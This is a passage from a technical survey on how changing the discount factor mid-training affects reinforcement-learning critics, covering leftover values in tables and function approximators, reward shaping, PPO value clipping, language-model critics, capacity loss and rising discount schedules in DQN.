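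If the developer later raises the discount back to 0.99, B is worth 8.18 again, but its estimate is still 0.97, so the agent keeps taking A. The temporary cut in the discount has changed the agent's behaviour permanently, unless the agent occasionally explores at random, which would repair the estimate slowly. The first ten exploratory walks leave Q(B) at 0.97, because the values along the first half of the corridor are already consistent with a discount of 0.99. The eleventh raises it to 1.20.

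Old values that are too low can cause lasting errors even without a second change. Suppose B instead gives a reward of 2 immediately and −5 after 20 steps. It is worth −2.09 at a discount of 0.99 and 1.94 at 0.8, so after the cut the agent should prefer it to A, which is worth 1. But an agent that never explores won't try B, so its estimate for B stays at −2.09. Old values that are too high get corrected because they lead the agent to try the action.

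### Evidence from changes in reward

The closest experiments on missed states change a reward and keep the discount fixed. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which uses an environment with two exits, T1 and T2. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent trains until it heads for T1 from most states. In the second, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area around T1 that it cannot leave without ending the episode. In the third, the agent can train everywhere again. The test measures whether it heads for T2 from the start of the third phase or needs more training first.

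Regret is the total shortfall in the third phase, measured in training steps. In a 25 × 4 grid with a discount of 0.97, regret was about 39,500 for Q-learning and 14,900 for Sarsa(λ), which updates values along the path it has just taken. An agent that learned a model of the environment and ran value iteration over the whole grid had zero regret. Another agent that learned the same kind of model but updated only the current state's value at each step had a regret of 1,720.

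To better isolate the effect of which states are updated, Wan and colleagues compared two agents that had the same kind of one-step model and made one value update per time step. One agent updated a randomly chosen state and the other updated its current state. They learned the first task equally well, but only the agent that updated random states switched to T2 during the second phase. The agent that updated its current state mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1, so partly updated values led to worse behaviour than wholly outdated ones.

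Larger agents had trouble too. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, on a version of MountainCar. Its best setting had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which also learn models, failed to adapt whether or not the replay buffer was cleared between phases. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup later got PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt by using separate models for different parts of the state space (*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

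*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes LoCA as a tool for analyzing whether an agent can carry new information to states it has not visited recently. Adapting to a discount change is easier in one respect, because the old transitions are still correct. A large replay buffer in LoCA keeps training the agent on the old reward of 4, but after a discount change such a buffer supplies valid data for distant states. An agent with an accurate one-step model can recompute every value without taking another step in the environment.

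This advantage disappears if the model predicts several steps at once. In the grid, regret rose from 1,680 with a one-step model to 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that multi-step predictions depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. Their multi-step models also predict a sum of rewards already discounted at γ, so changing γ would make those predictions wrong even if the policy stayed the same.

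### Old values as a shaping reward

A result about initial values helps explain how an agent behaves before the old values are gone. Potential-based shaping is a way to speed up learning by adding an extra reward to each step,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode the discounted extra rewards cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, provided the potential is zero at the end. Every path from a given state gets the same total, so shaping cannot change which policy is optimal.

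*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in addition to the ordinary reward, while the second starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives no shaping. If both learn from the same experiences with the same learning rate, every update changes both tables by the same amount, because the Φ in the second agent's initial values adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to its temporal-difference error. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under greedy, ε-greedy and softmax policies.

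When the discount changes, the old table becomes the initial table for learning at γ'. Each old Q-value is the sum of V_γ(s), the highest old value in that state, and the action's old advantage, Q_γ(s, a) − V_γ(s). By Wiewiora's result, the agent learns and acts exactly like one that starts with only the old advantages and receives an extra reward of γ'V_γ(s') − V_γ(s) at every step. In the corridor, this extra reward adds up to −8.18 after discounting, whichever action the agent takes. The early preference for B therefore comes entirely from the old advantages, which are 0 for B and −7.18 for A. The equivalence does not cover these advantages, because they depend on the action, and only further updates remove them.

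*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict". They do exclude many modern agents, because the proof assumes that values are stored in a table, and the actor in an actor-critic method does not choose actions by comparing Q-values.

Initial values still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora cites results showing that in goal-finding tasks, an agent whose initial values are too low can take exponentially long to explore, while one with high initial values needs only polynomial time if the environment is deterministic. When rewards are non-negative, lowering the discount factor leaves every old value either correct or too high, so the old values may encourage exploration. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that the benefit of shaping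 in a 25 × 25 grid depended on the initial Q-values.

Reward shaping can also preserve the old objective. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the agent's update rule. If a developer lowers the discount factor to γ' in the update but leaves the old γ in the shaping code, every step adds an extra (γ−γ')Φ(s') to the reward, and these terms don't cancel.

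If the potential is the old optimal value function V_γ, the average shaped reward for an action is r + γE[V_γ(s')] − V_γ(s), which is the action's old advantage. This is zero for the old best action and negative for any worse one, so the old policy remains optimal at every new discount, even γ' = 0. In the corridor, the average shaped reward is 0 for B and −7.18 for A. More training cannot correct the wrong preference for B, because complete backups converge to it.

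### Targets computed at the old discount

Unlike a raw reward, a stored return has the old discount built into it. In the constant-reward example, suppose a tenth of each state's training targets are stored returns of 100 and the rest are fresh one-step targets at γ' = 0.9. The critic converges to the solution of

$$V = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9V) + 0.1 \times 100$$

which is 57.4 instead of 10. Bootstrapping spreads the error from the stored returns into the fresh targets. If the fresh targets were full returns of 10, the critic would settle at 19.

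Stored advantages cause a similar problem for the actor, which keeps learning to prefer actions that were good under the old discount factor. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method, normally computes new returns and advantages for each batch, so the problem should last one batch at most. It could last longer in systems that train on older data.

*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) studies a system in which language models generate responses while training continues, so the responses come from earlier versions of the policy. It proves that a critic trained on this data without correction converges to the old policy's values. The policy is out of date here, rather than the discount factor, but the mechanism is similar. In both cases, fitting outdated targets more accurately only brings the critic closer to outdated values.

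A frozen critic has a similar effect when it supplies the bootstrapped values. In the constant-reward example, the new critic converges to 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 with one-step targets and to 41.4 with ten-step targets.

A frozen critic does less harm as a baseline, which an actor-critic method subtracts from the observed return to judge whether an action did better than expected. If the return is complete and the baseline depends only on the state, errors in the baseline add noise to the policy update but don't change its average direction.

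*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen critic as both baseline and reward while training a language model on mathematics. The critic's errors mattered when it served as the reward. It gave longer answers lower scores even when the problem and the correctness were the same, and a policy trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues removed the incentive to shorten answers by correcting the scores for length and then converting them to pass or fail.

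### Value clipping

Some versions of PPO also limit how far the critic's estimates can move in one batch. The loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new estimate and one for the new estimate clipped to within ε of its value at the start of the batch. Once an estimate has moved by ε towards a distant target, the clipped error is larger and moving the estimate further doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero.

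With ε = 0.2, an excess of 90 takes about 445 batches to fall below 1, even if the targets are exactly right. How much this matters depends on the scale of the values. *T1* (2026) trains language models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. It uses the same limit of 0.2, but its average reward is only about 0.35, so clipping is unlikely to delay a correction there by more than a few batches.

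The evidence that value clipping helps is mixed. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) found that it improved performance on some maps when combined with policy clipping, and suggested that it may help only when the critic's estimates have high variance. Unless rewards are scaled to keep values small, it makes sense to turn off value clipping or raise ε temporarily after a large discount cut.

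### Language-model critics that start with the wrong values

Some critics in language-model training begin with values learned for another purpose. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied PPO on mathematics problems that require long written reasoning. The critic commonly starts from the weights of a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses. Such a model tends to give low scores to the early parts of a response because they look incomplete, whereas a critic should predict the final reward from each point.

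With these starting values, the estimates rise along the response. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error, and these errors add up, giving earlier tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time) a larger advantage. Training then favoured early tokens, responses became much shorter, and performance fell. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by first training the critic alone on full returns from a fixed policy, then continuing to train it on full returns afterwards. On the AIME mathematics competition, with an 8,000-token context, standard PPO scored 5.6%. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4%, and adding the full-return targets raised it to 41.9%.

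Their experiments use γ = 1, which helps explain why ordinary training didn't remove the bias quickly. With no discounting, a λ-return has a contraction factor of 1, so a wrong value disappears only as the real reward propagates back from the end of the response. At λ = 0.95, the target bootstraps from values 20 tokens ahead on average, so correcting the start of an 8,000-token response would take roughly 400 complete backups.

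*VAPO* (2025) adopted the same two changes. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where a PPO critic was less accurate than a constant guess for about the first 150 training steps. Learning was faster and more stable when they trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand, or when they replaced its estimates with the batch average early in training.

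*T1* also compares a pretrained critic with one that wasn't pretrained. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that does no better than predicting a constant. Without pretraining, it started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 steps. With pretraining, it was never negative. But the two runs used different data and rewards, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from pretraining. In smaller runs, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat.

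Li and colleagues argue that PPO's instability came from large, noisy policy updates rather than from the critic, and report stable training once they took a single gradient step per batch. Their failed runs had policies that became too predictable or too random, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw responses get shorter, so both explanations could be right.

All these experiments keep the discount fixed, so they show only that wrong starting values can persist and damage a policy. They also suggest that explained variance may not reveal wrong values after a discount change. It compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the returns, so adding 90 to every estimate leaves it unchanged. Also checking the average error against fresh returns would reveal such an offset.

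Subtracting the batch average from the advantages, a common step in PPO, removes a uniform error but not one that varies with position. Zhao and colleagues found that the error from an outdated policy was largest near the start of a response. Lowering the discount factor would leave a similar pattern when the only reward comes at the end. If γ falls from 1 to 0.999, the old value is 1% too high ten tokens from the end and 2.7 times the correct value 1,000 tokens from the end.

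## What function approximation leaves behind

Unlike a table, a linear model or a neural network computes all its values from shared weights, but sharing weights doesn't by itself preserve old values. In the best-understood case, the weights learned at the old discount have no effect on where training ends.

### One end point from any starting weights

A linear critic describes each state by a fixed list of numbers, its features x(s), and combines them with learned weights *w*, so that V(s) = wᵀx(s). After each step, temporal-difference learning changes the weights by

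$$\Delta w = \eta \left[\, r + \gamma' V(s') - V(s) \,\right] x(s)$$

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that these updates lead to the same final weights from any starting point. The result holds if the policy is fixed and keeps returning to every state, and if training uses the states in the order the policy visits them. It also requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others, and that the learning rates shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite.

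When a developer lowers the discount to γ', the old weights become the starting point for learning at γ', and under these conditions every trace of them eventually disappears. The proof compares the current weights with the final weights *w\**. On average,

$$(w - w^*)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta w] \le -\eta\,(1-\gamma')\, \lVert V_w - V_{w^*} \rVert^2$$

where the last factor is the squared difference between the current and final values, averaged over the states the policy visits. As long as the values differ anywhere, the average update pulls the weights towards *w\**. Once the values agree everywhere, the weights must agree too, because independent features can produce a given set of values from only one set of weights.

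The final values are usually not quite correct, because a few features can't represent every value function. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound their error by (1−λγ')/(1−γ') times the smallest error that any weights could achieve. With one-step targets, this factor is 100 at a discount of 0.99 and 10 at 0.9, so lowering the discount tightens the bound. A critic trained from scratch at γ' would end with exactly the same error, so this error isn't left over from the old discount. Finding what the old discount left behind requires comparing the retrained critic with a fresh one as well as with the correct values.

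### Training on another policy's data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that linear temporal-difference learning can diverge when training samples states in different proportions from those in which the current policy visits them. This can easily happen after a discount cut, because a replay buffer still holds transitions from the old policy, in the proportions in which that policy visited them.

Suppose state X always leads to state Y, Y ends the episode, and neither gives a reward. The critic has a single weight *w* and values X at *w* and Y at 2*w*, so the correct weight is zero. With new discount γ' and learning rate η, an update at X changes *w* by η(2γ'−1)*w*. If training only ever updates X, then *w* grows by 8% per update at γ' = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and any excess left over from the old discount would grow with it. Updates at Y would more than cancel this growth. Cutting the discount below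 0.5 also removes the instability, because updates at X then shrink *w* toward zero.

A target network does not help here, because each refresh multiplies *w* by up to 1.8. Extra features may not help either. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) shows that temporal-difference learning is stable when the feature vectors of all state-action pairs are perpendicular to one another, but can diverge when they are only linearly independent. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a target network and extra features together guarantee convergence under a condition where neither is enough alone. Complete trajectories from episodic tasks satisfy this condition, but a buffer of isolated transitions may not.

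### Weights that training never moves

Deep networks often have more weights than their training data can determine. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* that such networks are not necessarily limited by their ability to represent the right values. But the extra weights break the condition that features be independent, so many different sets of weights give the same values in every state that training visits.

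*Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) proves that linear temporal-difference learning still converges in this case, though to a set of solutions instead of a single point. The point in that set that the averaged updates reach depends on the starting weights. All the solutions give the same values to the states that the policy keeps visiting. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) bounds the rate of convergence. In this bound, the starting weights matter only through their distance from the solution set, and the effect of that distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t* if the learning rate starts high enough. Neither result constrains the values of states that training has stopped visiting.

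Every update adds a multiple of x(s) to the weights, so training can move the weights only in directions spanned by the features of updated states. Any part of *w* perpendicular to all those features doesn't change, which is how values learned at the old discount factor survive.

Take two states that each lead back to themselves and give a reward of 1 per step. Their features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). At γ = 0.99 both are worth 100, and the weights (100, 50) produce exactly that. Now lower the discount to 0.9 and train only the first state. Its features involve only the first weight, which falls to 10. The second weight stays at 50. The first state's value is now correct at 10, while the second state's value is

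$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 50 = 46$$

where 10 is also correct. A table would have left this state at 100, so sharing weights removed 54 of the 90 points of excess and left 36. A fresh critic that started from zero weights and trained on the same data would value the second state at 6. More training on the first state changes nothing, because its temporal-difference error is already zero.

Bootstrapping can carry the leftover error back into the states that training does update. If the first state leads to the second in a tenth of its steps, but training still never updates the second, the first state's value settles at 33.8 and the second's at 60.3, when both should be 10.

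The old weight of 50 came from earlier training on the second state. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that with more features than states the fixed-point equation has many solutions, but that learning keeps the weights within the span of the state features, which contains only one solution. This holds for weights that start at zero. So if training at the new discount covers every state that the old training covered, a linear critic ends up with the same weights as a fresh critic, however many extra features it has. Old values can persist only in directions that the old training reached and the new training does not.

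*Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (2019) analyses wide neural networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights then takes the place of x(s), and the 0.6 in the example becomes the similarity between the gradients at two states. Outside this regime, the gradients change during training, so later updates may be able to change the values in directions that earlier ones could not.

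Noise in the updates also affects which weights a network settles on. *DR3* (2021) cites a result that when a network can fit its data perfectly in many ways, stochastic gradient descent settles only on fits that satisfy an extra condition. The paper derives a similar condition for temporal-difference learning. Random updates can therefore keep changing a network's weights after its training error has stopped falling, but these changes aren't guaranteed to bring values in unvisited states closer to correct.

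Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, slowly erases weight components in directions that training cannot reach. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴, the leftover weight of 50 takes about 69,000 updates to halve. Decay also moves the second state's value towards the fresh critic's value of 6, which is too low.

### Wrong values in rarely visited states

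Changing the discount factor can leave a network with wrong outputs for some inputs, internal features that still encode distant reward, or a reduced ability to learn. Each problem needs its own test, because a network can have any one without the others.

The critic's estimate for the second state in the example is wrong. To find errors like this, a developer can start episodes in states that recent training has rarely visited, follow the current policy, and compare the returns, discounted at γ', with the critic's estimates. An average error over the training data would miss them. In the example, the temporal-difference error is zero in the trained state and −3.6 in the other. If a fresh critic trained on the same data makes a similar error, the old discount isn't the cause.

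A Q-value critic's rarely visited inputs include actions the agent has stopped taking. The critic's estimates for those actions depend on how the network generalizes from other states and actions.

### Features that still encode distant reward

The last hidden layer of a network supplies features to the output layer, as x(s) does for a linear critic, but the network learns these features. The output layer can stop using a feature without erasing it. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) gives equations in which each feature changes, under temporal-difference learning, in proportion to the output layer's weight on it. If that weight falls to zero, the feature stops changing, though it may still track a reward hundreds of steps away.

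One way to look for such features is to train a small linear probe on the frozen features to predict the old-horizon excess V_γ − V_γ'. Under the recursion that Romoff and colleagues derived for this difference, the training target is (γ−γ')V_γ'(s') plus γ times the probe's own prediction for *s'*, so the probe needs no data beyond ordinary transitions.

A successful probe proves little on its own, because a critic trained only at γ' may also need to represent how far away a reward is. The probe has to do better on the retrained network than on such a critic. The clearest cases are rewards far beyond the new horizon. A reward of 10 that is 100 steps away contributes 3.7 to the value at a discount factor of 0.99 but about two billionths at 0.8, so training at 0.8 provides almost no signal for encoding it. Even if the probe does better on the retrained network, the feature it detects may not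 influence the agent's behaviour. To show that it does, one would have to remove the feature and see whether any values change.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that old features can do lasting damage. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes they altered the training set in one of three ways and gradually phased the alteration out. They used the full, correct set for the last 1,500 passes.

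| Alteration during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn afresh on each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Only part of the data available | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The classifiers ended up almost equally accurate on the training images, but those first trained on altered data made up to 58% more errors on new images, even after long training on correct data. When Igl and colleagues trained a new network to copy a damaged network's predictions on the training images, the new network recovered normal test accuracy. The damaged network's predictions on those images were therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was in its features.

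Igl and colleagues propose that networks reuse old features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 passes and then on correct data for another 800. After the first phase, they measured how useful the features were by fitting a new output layer to them on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy hardly affected the final result because the network replaced them, but features that gave about 60% led to a marked drop.

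These experiments changed the data and labels. In the reinforcement learning experiments, periodically copying the agent into a new network improved results on several games, but the listed settings kept the discount fixed at 0.99 or 0.999. A discount cut is probably milder for two reasons. The old transitions are still correct, so there is no equivalent of the missing data that did the most damage. The old values are also not random errors, so the network doesn't have to memorize arbitrary labels to fit them.

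Features learned at the old discount, however, are often only "good enough" for the new one. Across the corridor's 20 states, rescaling and shifting the old values at 0.99 explains about 80% of the variance in the correct values at 0.8. Fitting the rest requires a feature that changes sharply near the reward. The network had little reason to learn one at 0.99, where values fall by only 1% per step. If the CIFAR-10 result carries over, a moderate cut in the discount could do more lasting damage than a drastic one, because a drastic cut makes the old features less useful and so more likely to be replaced. This prediction needs a direct test before anyone relies on it.

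Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, varied the discount only between runs. They trained PPO on simulated robots with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, averaging each setting over 30 runs. The best critic discount was always below 1, even though they judged the agents on undiscounted reward. This is partly because a lower discount makes the targets less noisy. They also ran experiments with one-step targets, which reduce that advantage, and concluded that a lower discount makes good features easier to learn too. A critic first trained at a discount near 1 may therefore begin training at a lower one with relatively poor features. Finding out whether it keeps them would require an experiment that changes the discount within a run.

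In theory, the old features can also disappear. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney restate a result for an idealized network with infinitely many output layers, all with fixed random weights. With suitable scaling, its features converge to multiples of the value function at the current discount γ'. The features' earlier content decays as exp(−t(I−γ'P)), just as old values in a table do, so a component common to all states fades ten times faster at a discount of 0.9 than at 0.99. They caution that real networks take discrete steps and rarely have such large ensembles of output layers. The rectified linear unit, a common activation function in real networks, outputs zero for negative inputs and can also leave features stuck at zero.

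### A reduced ability to fit new targets

A network may also have correct outputs and harmless features but learn more slowly than it once did. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney call this capacity loss. They define a network's target-fitting capacity by its average error after training on new target functions for a fixed number of updates. For a discount change, the natural test is to train the old critic and a freshly initialized one on the same data and targets at γ', for the same number of updates, and compare their errors. The targets should come from outside both critics, for instance from complete returns, because otherwise a critic's own wrong values would affect its score.

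In the main experiment, networks of different sizes each learned 30 target functions one after another. The inputs were 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and each target function was the output of a new random network. Smaller networks fitted each new function less well than the last. The largest networks, with around a million parameters, fitted later functions better, so earlier training helped them.

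The same group then tested three kinds of Atari agent descended from DQN. They copied the agents' networks at different points in training and trained the copies to fit random targets. Later copies were "modestly worse" at fitting these targets in most of the games. The decline came from ordinary training at one discount, in which the targets keep changing because the policy and the bootstrapped values change.

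A more severe failure appeared in games where rewards are rare. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's features distinguish states. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rank fell sharply in some agents, most of all in one that learns a whole distribution of returns. In a version of *Pong* with fewer rewards, one agent made progress only after its rank recovered. A penalty that kept some outputs close to their initial values raised scores considerably in *Montezuma's Revenge* but slowed learning in a few other games.

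Their theory suggests how cutting the discount factor could make this worse. If the agent never receives a reward, the idealized network's features shrink to zero, and they shrink faster at a lower discount. A cut creates a similar situation in a real game with distant rewards, because it brings the correct values of most states close to zero. The critic could fit those values perfectly and still have lost the features it would need if the discount were raised again.

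*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reports a stronger effect over long sequences of tasks, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Standard networks eventually learned little better than shallow ones, and many of their units had become dormant or nearly identical. But the loss "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks". A single discount cut changes the target only once, and much less drastically than switching to an unrelated task, so it seems unlikely to cause much capacity loss by itself. The greater risk is that the critic has already lost capacity over a long run at the old discount, and then has to make a large correction late in training.

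### When the new values spread

Weight-sharing preserves part of an old value, but it also spreads corrections to states that the agent never revisits. In the two-state example, the second state lost 60% of its excess without being updated itself. Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data quickly overwrites what they learned from old data. This helps after a discount cut, when the developer wants the network to forget the old values.

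Whether this helps depends on whether the two states need the same correction. Suppose each state's feature vector has length 1, and call the dot product of two feature vectors their overlap. When the first state's value falls by 90, an unvisited state's value falls by 90 times the overlap. The table shows the result for an unvisited state whose value also needs to fall by 90, and for one that gives a final reward of 1 and whose value should not change.

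| Overlap | State worth 100 at 0.99 and 10 at 0.9 | State worth 1 at both discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 73 | −26 |
| 0.6 | 46 | −53 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −80 |

High overlap nearly corrects the values of the first kind of state but makes those of the second much worse. Most of the excess value left over from the old horizon varies slowly from state to state, and networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so spreading corrections across states should usually help. It is most likely to hurt near the end of an episode or just before a large reward, where neighbouring states need very different corrections.

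Spreading also speeds up learning in states that the agent does visit. If training updates both states in the original example at a learning rate of 0.1, each correction helps the other state too. An excess of 90 then falls below 1 after 279 updates of both states, compared with 448 in a table. But differences between the two states shrink more slowly, by 0.4% per update instead of the 1% in a table.

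The old discount is partly responsible for the overlap between states. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney note that training tends to give similar features to inputs with similar targets, which can make the inputs harder to tell apart when their targets diverge. For example, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.106 in ten steps are both worth 1 at a discount of 0.99, but at 0.9 the delayed reward is worth only 0.39. A critic that learned to treat the two situations alike will at first apply the same correction to both, and it needs data from both to separate them.

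Coverage is therefore the most important factor that a developer can control. With a large network and a replay buffer that still includes the states from earlier training, the new targets cover nearly all the states that the old ones did, and the linear theory predicts little or no leftover excess in the values if training is stable. An agent that learns only from its latest experience is more likely to keep some of that excess. After a cut in the discount factor, it may stop visiting the states where it used to pursue distant rewards, which are the states where the old values were highest.

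## Discount schedules set in advance

The best-known discount schedules all raise γ while a neural network is training, whereas the cut examined so far lowers it. One of them also drops γ back to its starting value many times.

Raising the discount factor in stages is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* credits Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997) with the advice to start training with a very short horizon, even γ = 0, and to raise the discount factor repeatedly, but only after some success in learning at each stage. Prokhorov and Wunsch worked on adaptive critics, forerunners of actor-critic methods.

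### Why start with a short horizon

Values at a low discount are easier to learn, because the critic needs fewer backups to reach them, its targets are less noisy, and its mistakes spread less. Faster convergence is a weaker reason than it looks, because the critic converges to the short-horizon values and still has to get from there to the long-horizon ones. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that two critics start from zero. One uses the final discount γ throughout and has the values *W*. The other follows a schedule γ_k that rises to γ and has the values *V*. If V_k ≤ W_k in every state, then

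$$r + \gamma_k P V_k \le r + \gamma P W_k$$

so the critic on the schedule never gets ahead. Both critics approach the final values from below, which means that the one on the schedule is always at least as far away. With a constant reward of 1, 80 backups at 0.99 bring the estimate from 0 to 55.2. With 40 backups at 0.95 followed by 40 at 0.99, it reaches only 44.8. Under exact backups, then, a rising schedule can't make the values converge sooner. Any benefit has to come from less noise, smaller approximation errors, or a better policy along the way.

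A shortage of data is another reason to start low. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent with an inaccurate model of its environment can do better if it plans at a lower discount than the one in its objective. A simple bound shows why. Let *H* be the effective horizon of the objective, *h* the horizon the agent plans with, and *n* the number of samples it has of each action in each state. Its loss from planning is at most about

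$$R_{\max}\left[ (H - h) + \frac{c\,h^2}{\sqrt{n}} \right]$$

where *c* depends on the size of the problem and the confidence required. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant reward. The second is the effect of errors in the model, which shrink as 1/√n but do more damage over a long horizon. The bound is smallest at h = √n/(2c), up to a maximum of *H*. With c = 1, 10,000 samples would justify a horizon of 50 steps and 40,000 samples a horizon of 100. A schedule built on this bound would double the horizon each time the data quadrupled. It would never shorten the horizon, because the agent only gains data.

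### A rising discount in DQN

François-Lavet and colleagues tested a rising discount on DQN, the Atari agent. Part of their motivation came from the "marshmallow" experiments, in which young children gradually become able to wait for a larger reward. Every 250,000 steps they changed the discount according to

$$\gamma_{k+1} = 1 - 0.98\,(1 - \gamma_k)$$

Each change lengthened the effective horizon by about 2%. The discount reached 0.99 at 20 million steps, after 80 changes, which implies it started near 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100. The comparison agent used 0.99 throughout.

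They trained both versions five times on each of five games. Each run's score was its best average in any periodic evaluation. The table gives the mean score over the five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Game | Constant γ = 0.99 | Rising γ |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 7,960 (7,527–8,262) | 13,031 (12,828–13,351) |
| Seaquest | 4,072 (2,941–4,774) | 6,095 (2,570–11,717) |
| Enduro | 846 (777–950) | 996 (929–1,099) |
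| Beam Rider | 8,699 (8,379–9,201) | 9,741 (9,011–10,389) |
| Breakout | 363 (346–374) | 356 (351–362) |

The clearest result was on Q*bert, where the worst run with a rising discount factor beat the best run with a constant one by 55%. On Breakout, the schedule made almost no difference.

The average for Seaquest is misleading. Two of the runs with a rising discount scored above 11,000, but the other three scored about 2,575, lower than any run with a constant discount. The median fell from 4,280 to 2,583. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that a low discount reduces exploration, so the agent can settle into a mediocre strategy and never discover parts of the game. In one example, a rule that increased random exploration helped the agent escape such a strategy. If that explanation is right, the early discount affected those runs through the experience they collected. More backups at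 the higher discount would not help, because the data did not contain the rewards the agent had missed.

The schedule's advantage was much smaller after 50 million steps. This longer comparison added a sixth game and a third version of the agent. In that version, the learning rate also fell by 2% every 250,000 steps, starting from what François-Lavet and colleagues describe as twice the original rate.

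| Game | Both constant | Rising γ only | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

The rising discount alone was ahead on three games and slightly behind on three. Its lead on Q*bert had shrunk from 64% to 8%, so it had mostly sped up learning there. Combining it with a falling learning rate scored highest on every game, but the comparison doesn't include a constant discount with a falling learning rate, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the discount. The comparison may also use fewer runs. The Enduro scores in the first two columns are lower than the five-run averages at 20 million steps, which could not happen if they were best-so-far scores from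 the same runs.

The combination would also be awkward to reverse. Over the first 20 million steps, the learning rate and 1−γ each fall to about a fifth of their starting values, so a uniform error in a table of values would shrink about 25 times more slowly per update at the end than at the beginning. Lowering γ later would restore 1−γ but not the learning rate.

### Overestimation beyond 0.99

François-Lavet and colleagues also let the discount factor keep rising after it reached 0.99. Scores on Q*bert and Seaquest then fell sharply, and the critic's average estimates were far too high.

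DQN tends to overestimate values because its targets use the highest of several noisy Q-values, which is often an overestimate. Bootstrapping accumulates this bias over the effective horizon. The gap between the best action and the next best usually grows more slowly than the horizon, because a short delay reduces the return only slightly when the discount factor is close to 1. The bias can therefore eventually outweigh the differences that determine the agent's choices. Under the rule, γ rises from 0.99 to 0.995 in only 8.6 million more steps, which doubles the horizon again.

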